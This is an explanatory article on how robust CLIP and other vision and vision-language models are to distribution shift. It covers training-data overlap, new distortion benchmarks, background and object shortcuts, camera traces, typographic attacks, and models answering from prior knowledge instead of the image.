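Zhouxing Shi and colleagues objected in 2023 that effective robustness is misleading when models have different training data, because it uses ImageNet accuracy to predict how well every model should do on other tests. The ImageNet test contains the kind of picture most familiar to a network trained on ImageNet, but for CLIP it is another unfamiliar test. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy therefore understates how well it does on pictures like those it was trained on, so the predicted accuracy on sketches or art is too low and CLIP easily exceeds it.

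An experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. They trained one CLIP model on about 200 million LAION images and another on the same images plus ImageNet's training set, which made up 0.6% of the total. The extra images raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.1% to 68.7%, and average accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet from 46.9% to 47.6%. If the baseline predicts one extra point on the shifted sets for each extra point on ImageNet, the second model's effective robustness is almost 6 points lower, although it is slightly more accurate on the shifted images.

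Shi and colleagues propose predicting shifted accuracy from several familiar tests, at least one for each source of training data:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f),\ \text{acc}_{\text{web}}(f)\big)$$

Here acc_web is accuracy on held-out pictures from the web collection. CLIP-like models lose much of their apparent advantage under this measure.

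The objection weakens the comparison between ImageNet and YFCC, but it doesn't affect the comparison of captions and labels on ImageNet-Captions, because both networks trained on the same pictures. It also doesn't change the measured accuracy, and a model that recognises more of the art in ImageNet-R is more useful for art whatever the reason. But training data closer to the test becomes a serious alternative to greater robustness as an explanation for the gain.

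### Removing pictures that resemble the test

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so researchers study this question with LAION. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP-style model was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images, recognising 35% of those with no close match and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate. This could mean that the model benefits from having seen similar pictures, or that typical sketches are both common on the web and easy to recognise.

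To tell these apart, the researchers removed the similar pictures and trained new models from scratch. They measured the similarity *s* of two images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. If *T* is the test set, they kept a LAION image *x* only if

$$s(x,t) \;\le\; \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(z,t) \qquad \text{for every } t \in T$$

Suppose the ImageNet training image most similar to a test sketch of a teapot has a similarity of 0.6 to it. Every LAION image with a higher similarity to that sketch would be removed, and the same would be done for every other sketch. No sketch would then have a closer match in the remaining LAION images than in ImageNet. The training data included ImageNet itself in every case.

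| Pictures removed from about 201 million | Number removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% | 23.3% |
| Similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% | 22.7% |
| Similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% | 23.4% |
| Similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% | 22.2% |

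Removing the similar pictures lowered accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points. Having fewer pictures can't explain this drop, because an earlier cut from about 400 million images to 200 million, which removed redundant ones, had lowered accuracy by less than a point. The similar pictures therefore help, but they account for only about 15% of CLIP's advantage over a model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy. Such a model would be expected to recognise about 14% of the sketches, 36 points below CLIP.

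On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the removal made almost no difference. Few pictures in LAION resembled these tests more closely than ImageNet's own pictures did, so near-copies can't explain the gains on unusual viewpoints and difficult photographs.

Much of the web data in LAION contributed little to recognising ImageNet's classes. When the researchers removed the 100 million pictures least similar to a test set, accuracy on that test stayed about the same. They also built a set of 100 million images, a quarter of LAION-400M's nominal size, that gave roughly the same accuracy as the 200 million.

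### Removing whole styles

A model trained without close matches to the test sketches has still seen many other sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by several of the same researchers, removed sketches from the training data altogether. They sorted LAION images into LAION-Natural, about 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, about 16 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures. They then compared CLIP models trained only on photographs with models trained on random LAION samples of the same size, in which an estimated 8–14% of the pictures were renditions.

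Without renditions in the training data, CLIP was much less accurate on them, whatever the size of the training set. The paper concludes, in a passage quoted by Kempf and colleagues, that performance fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models. When the researchers replaced some of the photographs with the same number of renditions, accuracy on renditions improved greatly. The training set stayed the same size, so the improvement came from the kind of picture rather than the amount of data.

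The two removal studies are consistent, given how many renditions were left in the training data. If 8% of the 200 million LAION images were renditions, there were about 16 million of them. Removing the 8.3 million pictures most similar to ImageNet-Sketch would leave at least 7 million renditions, even if every removed picture was one. A model could still learn from these what a drawn handle or ear looks like.

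Kempf and colleagues provide evidence that models can combine knowledge in this way, for example by learning from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats to recognise sketches of dogs. In the table above, however, training on sketches of other classes didn't help with the 15 test classes, and even lowered accuracy when the training data also contained other styles. The models had trained on sketches of the 330 other classes, all of which were possible answers in the test, so they probably learned the shortcut of predicting one of those classes for any sketch. When the researchers trained models on sketches of objects that weren't among the possible answers, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. A model trained on sketches of the 15 test classes themselves scored 44.3%.

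So models can partly transfer knowledge from photographs to a style they have seen applied to other things. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this kept accuracy high in the first removal study, but they note other possible causes. One is that LAION probably still contained sketches of the same objects that looked different from the test images.

These results mean that ImageNet-R tests different things in the two models. A ResNet trained on ImageNet has to apply what it learned from photographs to a style it has almost never seen, while for CLIP the benchmark is closer to an ordinary test on new pictures of a familiar kind. CLIP's advantage is real and useful, but much of it comes from having seen art in training.

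### LAION-C: distortions that are hard to find online

ImageNet-C has the same problem, because blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six distortions that web-trained models were unlikely to have seen:

- **Mosaic:** small pictures of similar colour replace the tiles of the image.
- **Vertical lines:** short, bent line segments redraw the image in its own colours.
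- **Glitch:** strips of the image move sideways and the colour channels drift apart.
- **Checkerboard:** neighbouring squares become much brighter or darker.
- **Geometric shapes:** overlapping circles, squares and stars cover the image.
- **Stickers:** small patches of other photographs cover the image.

They applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet validation images from 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and tool. They tested 58 models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. Many earlier experiments showed images for only 200 milliseconds, so short exposure is a less convincing explanation for human errors here.

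| Viewer | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitch | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-L | 53.6% | 58.2% | 78.2% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 66.8% |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L, fine-tuned | 52.6% | 49.8% | 68.2% | 98.6% | 55.4% | 22.4% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 46.4% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 71.4% | 42.4% | 17.6% | 47.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
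| Best person for each distortion | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 47.0% |

The ResNet-50 was far less accurate than the average person, as in the 2018 experiments. The transformer trained on labels from the larger ImageNet collection was about as accurate as the average person, so a model can reach that level without training on captions. EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, beat the average person on every distortion. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%.

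### How new were the distortions?

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar than ImageNet-C's. They easily found LAION pictures that resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. Models that had nearly levelled off on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C did much worse on LAION-C and differed more from each other. On a standard measure of distance, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C was about 40 from it.

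The measure is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. An encoder turns each image into a list of features, and the distance compares the averages μ and the spreads Σ of the features in two collections:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

For a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature averages 5 in one collection and 8 in the other, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10.

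The result is less independent than it looks because the encoder was a CLIP-trained vision transformer. A distortion that CLIP handles poorly will move its features a long way, so a large distance may partly reflect how difficult the distortion is for CLIP. An average over whole collections also cannot rule out that LAION contains some similar pictures. Glitch effects, for example, are an established kind of digital art, and Li and colleagues based theirs on a public program.

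Difficulty alone isn't good evidence that a distortion is unfamiliar, since very heavy blur is both familiar and hard. Li and colleagues also tuned the strongest level of each distortion until people or a particular vision transformer could only guess, so low scores at that level were by design.

Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that the distortions were new to the model, though they ran it to check that the distorted images were still recognisable. They trained a large CLIP model on about 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitches. A model already used to these effects would have had less to learn. On the checkerboard it started at 88.2% and had little room to improve, so the experiment can't show whether that distortion was new or just easy.

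### Is it fair to compare the best with the best?

Li and colleagues compare the best model with the best person for each distortion. Each person saw only two distortions, so about six people judged each one, and the 55.2% in the table is not any one person's score. A score of 50% on 300 questions has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the best of six equally skilled people would by chance appear 3 or 4 points better than they are. Choosing the best of 58 models also favours the models, but EVA02-L's lead over the average person is too consistent for that to explain.

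Training is a more serious difference. The images come from ImageNet's validation set. EVA02-L had been fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, while the people had about ten minutes of practice with the task. EVA02-L had also learned by predicting hidden parts of images, which may have prepared it for covered objects. The best CLIP-trained model had only a small lead over the best people.

The results for shapes and stickers are also uncertain, because *LAION-C* reports conflicting figures for one large CLIP model. Its main results give 64.4% for shapes and 24.6% for stickers, but its figures for the five distortion strengths average 12.3% and 45.4%. Without these two distortions, EVA02-L averages 70.9%, the fine-tuned CLIP model 67.3%, the best people 63.9% and the average person 54.6%. The order stays the same, but the models' lead now comes mostly from the checkerboard. The best people beat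 every listed model on mosaics and matched EVA02-L on glitches.

A model can also answer correctly without recognizing the object. The strongest stickers covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models used the visible background.

The models' mistakes differed from people's. Error consistency between models and people mostly ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Li and colleagues had found similar values in earlier work with older models, and they conclude that the new models are more accurate but not more human-like.

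That conclusion needs a comparison between people, which this experiment can't provide because only one person saw each image. A perfect score of 1 is also impossible when accuracies differ. If a person gets 50% right and a model 70%, they can agree on at most 80% of the images, so the highest possible score is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.6. A score of 0.45 is therefore closer to the maximum than it seems, although 0.15 is still low.

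### How can both findings be right?

CLIP did badly on art when its training data contained only photographs, yet web-trained models did well on distortions that were probably very rare in their training data. The results are compatible because the training data for the models tested on LAION-C kept its full variety, including drawings, collages, posters and damaged photographs. Training on such varied images would have favored learning several cues for each object. A new distortion may destroy some of those cues and leave others. A checkerboard distortion, for instance, changes the brightness of each square but leaves many of the outlines inside it.

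Kempf and colleagues trained models on several styles of image, but without a set of sketches. Accuracy on sketches was 30.1%, compared with 19.5% after training mostly on photographs and 44.3% when training included sketches of the test classes. Training on a variety of styles helped with the missing style, but not as much as including it.

This stops working with doodles. A model trained on the other styles recognised only 4.8% of them, while one trained on doodles of the same classes recognised more than half. Inside the networks, doodles shared fewer features with the other styles than those styles shared with each other. Variety seems to help with a new condition only if the model can still use the features it learned from familiar pictures. Running LAION-C on models trained only on LAION's photographs would test this directly. If variety protects the other models, these should lose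 accuracy on the new distortions.

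## Which shortcuts remain in web-trained models?

Web-trained models still make more mistakes when an object appears on an unusual background, beside a misleading object or with the wrong word written on it. They also pick up invisible traces left by the camera and by image compression. In 2025, the leading language models that accept images often answered questions about a familiar object based on what is usually true of it and missed a change in the picture.

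### Animals on unusual backgrounds

ImageNet-A and similar tests target the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal to target CLIP's own weaknesses. They collected photographs of ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran a small CLIP model on the photographs and kept 45 animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. The easy group contains 7,174 photographs of the animals on their best backgrounds, and the hard group contains 5,926 photographs of them on their worst.

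The small model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees. The table shows the results for several CLIP models. The letters in a model's name give its size, from B up to bigG, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

| Model | Training images | Easy group | Hard group | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
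| ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

The first row exaggerates the problem because the groups were built around that model's failures. The other models weren't used to select the groups, so their drops are better evidence that CLIP models share a weakness. Wang and colleagues also found that ImageNet-trained networks lost less accuracy than CLIP models. This doesn't show that ImageNet-trained networks are more robust in general, because the test favours them in the same way ImageNet-A favours CLIP.

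Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better-selected data help, but more data alone does not. A smaller drop in accuracy from the easy group to the hard group can also come from general improvement. Between the ViT-B/16 and the ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B, the error rate fell from 26.8% to 12.4% in the easy group and from 46.8% to 23.0% in the hard group. Both rates roughly halved, so the largest model was still almost twice as likely to fail in the hard group as in the easy group.

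### Was the background to blame?

Unusual backgrounds often come with other changes. A flamingo photographed against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is usually standing. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, therefore examined which parts of the picture CLIP's answers depended on. Their method groups similar patches of an image, blocks one group at a time and measures how much the image's similarity to the predicted class name falls. If *s* is the original similarity and *s*ₖ the similarity with group *k* blocked, the importance of that group is

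$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

They compared the important regions with the outline of the animal and counted an error as background-driven if those regions matched the background better.

A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the photographs in the easy group and 46.6% in the hard group. Only 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group were background-driven, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of each group's photographs. Background-driven errors therefore account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. About 60% of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

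But this method can miss errors where the background decides between two similar animals. Suppose a jaguar's coat adds 5 points to "jaguar" and 4.8 to "cheetah", and the grass adds 0.5 to "cheetah". The model answers "cheetah" with 5.3 points, 4.8 of them from the animal. The method would probably not attribute this error to the background, even though the model would have been right without the grass.

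Removing the background is a more direct test. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) did this with OCCAM, a method that isolates the object before classification. For two strong CLIP models, the gaps between the groups stayed at about 10 and 6 points with or without OCCAM. The background therefore can't be the only cause, and the animals themselves must differ in ways that affect classification, such as their pose or size.

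Agarwal and colleagues built a test set called COVAR to vary these properties separately. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 backgrounds. They then changed the size, viewpoint and orientation, which gave 396,000 images in all. The most accurate of the 18 models they tested was a large CLIP model trained on DFN-5B, a filtered web collection:

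| Change to the image | Accuracy | Share of errors driven by the background |
|---|---|---|
| New background only | 65.2% | 15.9% |
| New background, rotated | 61.7% | 15.4% |
| New background, upside down | 55.0% | 14.9% |
| New background, different size | 39.3% | 30.4% |
| New background, different viewpoint | 36.7% | 16.8% |

Changing the object's size or the viewpoint lowered accuracy by more than 25 points, but only the change in size nearly doubled the share of background-driven errors. This makes sense because a smaller object shows less detail and leaves more background in the picture. The losses may be smaller on real photographs, since an image editor can damage the object while changing its surroundings.

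### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut if most test images show objects in their usual surroundings. Worst-group accuracy avoids this by dividing the images into groups and reporting only the lowest accuracy. If *D*_g contains the images *x* and labels *y* of group *g*, and *f*(*x*) is the model's answer, then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

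where **1** is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds placed on land or water backgrounds:

| Bird | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Land bird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP correctly classifies 70.1% of waterbirds on land, its worst group. If a test had equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, with 95% of each kind on its usual background, CLIP's average accuracy would be 93%, and few people would suspect that it does so much worse on one group.

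### When the background and a nearby object both mislead

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured worst-group accuracy for 194 public models that match images with text. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. None had further training for the tests.

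One test, CelebA, uses photographs of celebrities. The model has to decide whether a person's hair is blonde, and gender is the misleading cue because few of the blonde people are men. In the other, UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars (compacts, sports cars and sedans) from country cars (trucks, jeeps and pickups). The two misleading cues are the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The car, background and object can each be city or country, which makes eight groups, including city cars on country backgrounds beside a cow.

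The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings of the models. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were generally more accurate on ImageNet, but model size had almost no relation to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy. Two models scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet, but 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst UrbanCars groups.

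Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger models scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. But the UrbanCars score rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, and some of the changes were very large. In one family, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as the models grew. These results are good evidence that larger models are not reliably better on this test, but only weak evidence that they are worse.

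### What the car test can and can't show

A model can score low on UrbanCars without using a shortcut, because the task has only two possible answers. Random guessing would score about 50% in every group. A model that always answered "country car" would have a worst-group accuracy of 0%, even though it ignored the background. A change in a model's general preference for one answer could therefore explain some of the large swings.

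The wording of the class descriptions can change this preference. When Sarridis and colleagues used different phrases, the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and with training set size from 0.41 to 0.49. Model size still mattered least on UrbanCars.

Comparing groups gives better evidence of a shortcut. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues matched the car and 0.16 when both were misleading. A general bias toward one type of car wouldn't easily explain this difference, because both sets contain city cars and country cars. The difference suggests that larger models improved more on images with helpful surroundings than on images with misleading ones.

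Composite images let researchers control every combination of car, background and object, which would be nearly impossible with ordinary photographs. But the images look artificial, and cars are only one kind of object. CounterAnimal, by contrast, uses real photographs of 45 kinds of animal but offers little control over what changes between them.

### Does more data help?

The two studies seem to disagree about what makes models more robust. CounterAnimal favoured larger models and showed little benefit from more data, while the study of 194 models found the reverse. Part of the explanation is probably the range of training sets. These are the average worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars for models trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection that comes in four sizes:

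| Training examples | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars |
|---|---|
| 13 million | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 60.8% |

More data helped a great deal up to a billion examples, but not beyond. The smallest training set for CounterAnimal's CLIP models had about 400 million images, so that study would have missed most of the improvement. The models trained on 13 million examples were also very weak overall, with only 3.8% ImageNet accuracy, so their gains from more data may have little to do with shortcuts.

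The results of both studies favour carefully selected data. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection, averaged 78.7% on their worst UrbanCars groups, compared with 54.1% for models trained on a similarly large unfiltered collection. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because DFNDR-2B also contains extra training information produced by other models, and the two groups of models had different designs. Sarridis and colleagues therefore go too far in attributing the whole difference to selection.

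DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B offer a closer comparison because they draw on the same web data, which was filtered for DataComp-1B. Models trained on either collection averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, models trained on DataComp-1B averaged 81.1%, compared with 52.7% for CommonPool-1B. These averages also mix different models, but they suggest that filtering for better matches between images and text removes some shortcuts and leaves others.

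### Traces of the camera

Images contain some cues that people can't see. JPEG compression leaves faint regular patterns, and lenses and camera settings leave traces too. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) reports that these traces affected how similar an encoder's representations of two images were. A search for pictures of the same object could therefore favour pictures from the same kind of camera.

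In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) attribute this to links between cameras and content in the training data. In LAION, for instance, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. A model that detects traces of a long lens can use them to predict the caption, just as the X-ray networks used signs of the hospital to predict pneumonia.

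To test this explanation, the researchers recompressed ImageNet's training images with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned one combination to each class and varied how often images of that class received it. When the link between class and compression was strong, a ResNet-50 trained on these images learned to use the compression to identify the class. It became less accurate on ordinary test images but more accurate on test images compressed by the same rule. Its features also revealed more about resizing and camera make, although the researchers hadn't linked either to the classes.

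In a second experiment, using captions and real camera data, Stojnić and colleagues trained CLIP models on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images, with weak, ordinary or strong links between camera settings and topics. The models trained on the set with the strongest links were the most sensitive to the camera and the least accurate at recognising content. The lower accuracy may have another cause, though, because the researchers strengthened the links by keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera settings, which probably made the pictures less varied.

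### How much do these traces change predictions?

Stojnić and colleagues measured the effect by classifying images according to their nearest neighbours in the encoder's features. In the first version of the test, only the example images of the right class had the same compression as the test image. In the second, only the examples of the wrong classes did. A model that got 80% right in the first version and 74% in the second would have a distraction score of 6 points, even though the content of the images was the same in both.

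This test is deliberately harsh, since compression never separates the right class from all the wrong ones so completely in an ordinary collection. It shows that the traces can change an answer, but not how often they do in normal use.

Blurring training images, changing their colours and converting some to greyscale made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to camera traces. Its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, but only from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C. These gains may not come from removing the traces, because Hermann and colleagues found that similar changes also raise a network's shape bias.

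Another remedy adds a layer to a trained model. The layer changes the features until a second model can no longer predict the JPEG settings from them. This also reduced sensitivity to other traces. It often improved CLIP-style models on the three shifted tests but sometimes made DINOv2 worse, perhaps because DINOv2 was already less sensitive to the traces. A drawback of removing the traces is that they help detect AI-generated images. Networks trained on data in which compression was strongly linked to class detected these images better than an ordinary ResNet-50.

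### Written words and ambiguous names

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This attack takes only a pen and paper, unlike an adversarial perturbation. The weakness probably comes from training on web captions, which often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign or a book cover. Reading those words helps a model match images with text.

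Larger CLIP models still respond to written words. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) split the features of four CLIP vision transformers into thousands of components and calculated how much each contributed to the model's scores. They found hundreds of components with unexpected effects, including some that respond to text in the image. This shows that written words influence the scores, but it doesn't show how often they override the object.

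Some of the other unexpected components came from ambiguous class names. The word "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, so an image encoder could recognise the bird and still match it to the wrong meaning. A more specific name would fix this without changing the image encoder. Training a classifier directly on the image features also avoids the problem, but Dreyer and colleagues found that such classifiers relied more on shortcuts in their training data. One trained to recognise skin cancer used background features.

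Models can also learn to associate words with a particular appearance. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, searched a collection of faces with the word "good" and found that AIMv2, a recent encoder, favoured smiling people. When they searched for "person", the share of Asian women among the highest-ranked images was 18.7 percentage points higher than in the whole collection. A second collection showed a similar gap of 16.8 points. Accuracy tests can easily miss these shortcuts because no result in such a search is strictly wrong.

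### When prior knowledge overrides the picture

A multimodal language model can also answer from what it knows about the world. For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers altered pictures of familiar things and asked models to count the changed parts. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on 1,392 images. These are the average accuracies of the five models:

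| Subject | Typical change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | A bird with three legs | 2.1% |
| Game boards | An extra row or column | 2.3% |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on an Adidas-like logo | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe too many | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess positions | A missing piece | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | Circles that really do differ in size | 50.9% |

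The overall average was 17.1%. The questions about illusions inflate this figure because they had only two possible answers and half of their images were unaltered. Without them, the average is about 11%.

The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but a model that has learned that birds have two legs can answer correctly without counting them. Only the altered pictures distinguish counting from memory, and on those, 75.7% of the answers matched the usual number or the familiar answer. People working under a time limit did far better than the models, though their scores of about 45% to 96% show that the task was not trivial.

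Vo and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out later in 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored high on the visual tasks of VisRO in 2026, but those tasks are not designed to test models on pictures that contradict a familiar answer. A model could do well on them and still miss a bird's third leg, so the score doesn't show whether newer models have overcome the problem.

### Is the image encoder or the language model at fault?

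Wrong answers about the altered animals could mean that the image encoder failed to capture the extra leg or that the language model didn't use that information. Vo and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's features. The probe was right 95.3% of the time in a leg-counting task, so the features contained the information. The researchers suspect that the language model's prior knowledge interfered.

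The probe isn't conclusive. It needs access to the encoder's features, which the companies behind the five main models don't provide, so the result presumably comes from other models. The extra legs were added by an image generator, so if the probe compared edited animals with unedited ones, it could have used traces of the editing, which encoders are good at detecting.

Adding text to the images gives separate evidence that prior knowledge affects the models' answers. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name on an altered image, such as "Adidas" on the four-striped logo, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points. The name doesn't indicate how many stripes the image contains, but it can prompt the model to give the usual number. This is a milder test than the apple with the "iPod" label, because the word fits the picture.

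Yet knowledge from text can't explain all the errors. The researchers invented the patterned grids for the test, so the models could not have memorised them. When a model miscounted the odd cell, its answer followed the surrounding pattern 56% of the time. Removing the background from the altered images raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%, which shows that the rest of the picture also influenced the count. This doesn't show whether the errors arose in the encoder or the language model, because a simpler picture is easier for the encoder to represent and also gives the language model fewer cues to the usual answer.

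Tools for cropping and enlarging images raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 23.2% to 25.1%, and the model used them for fewer than a third of the questions. It was more accurate when it spent longer with the tools, so some of its errors probably came from answering too soon rather than from an inability to see the change.
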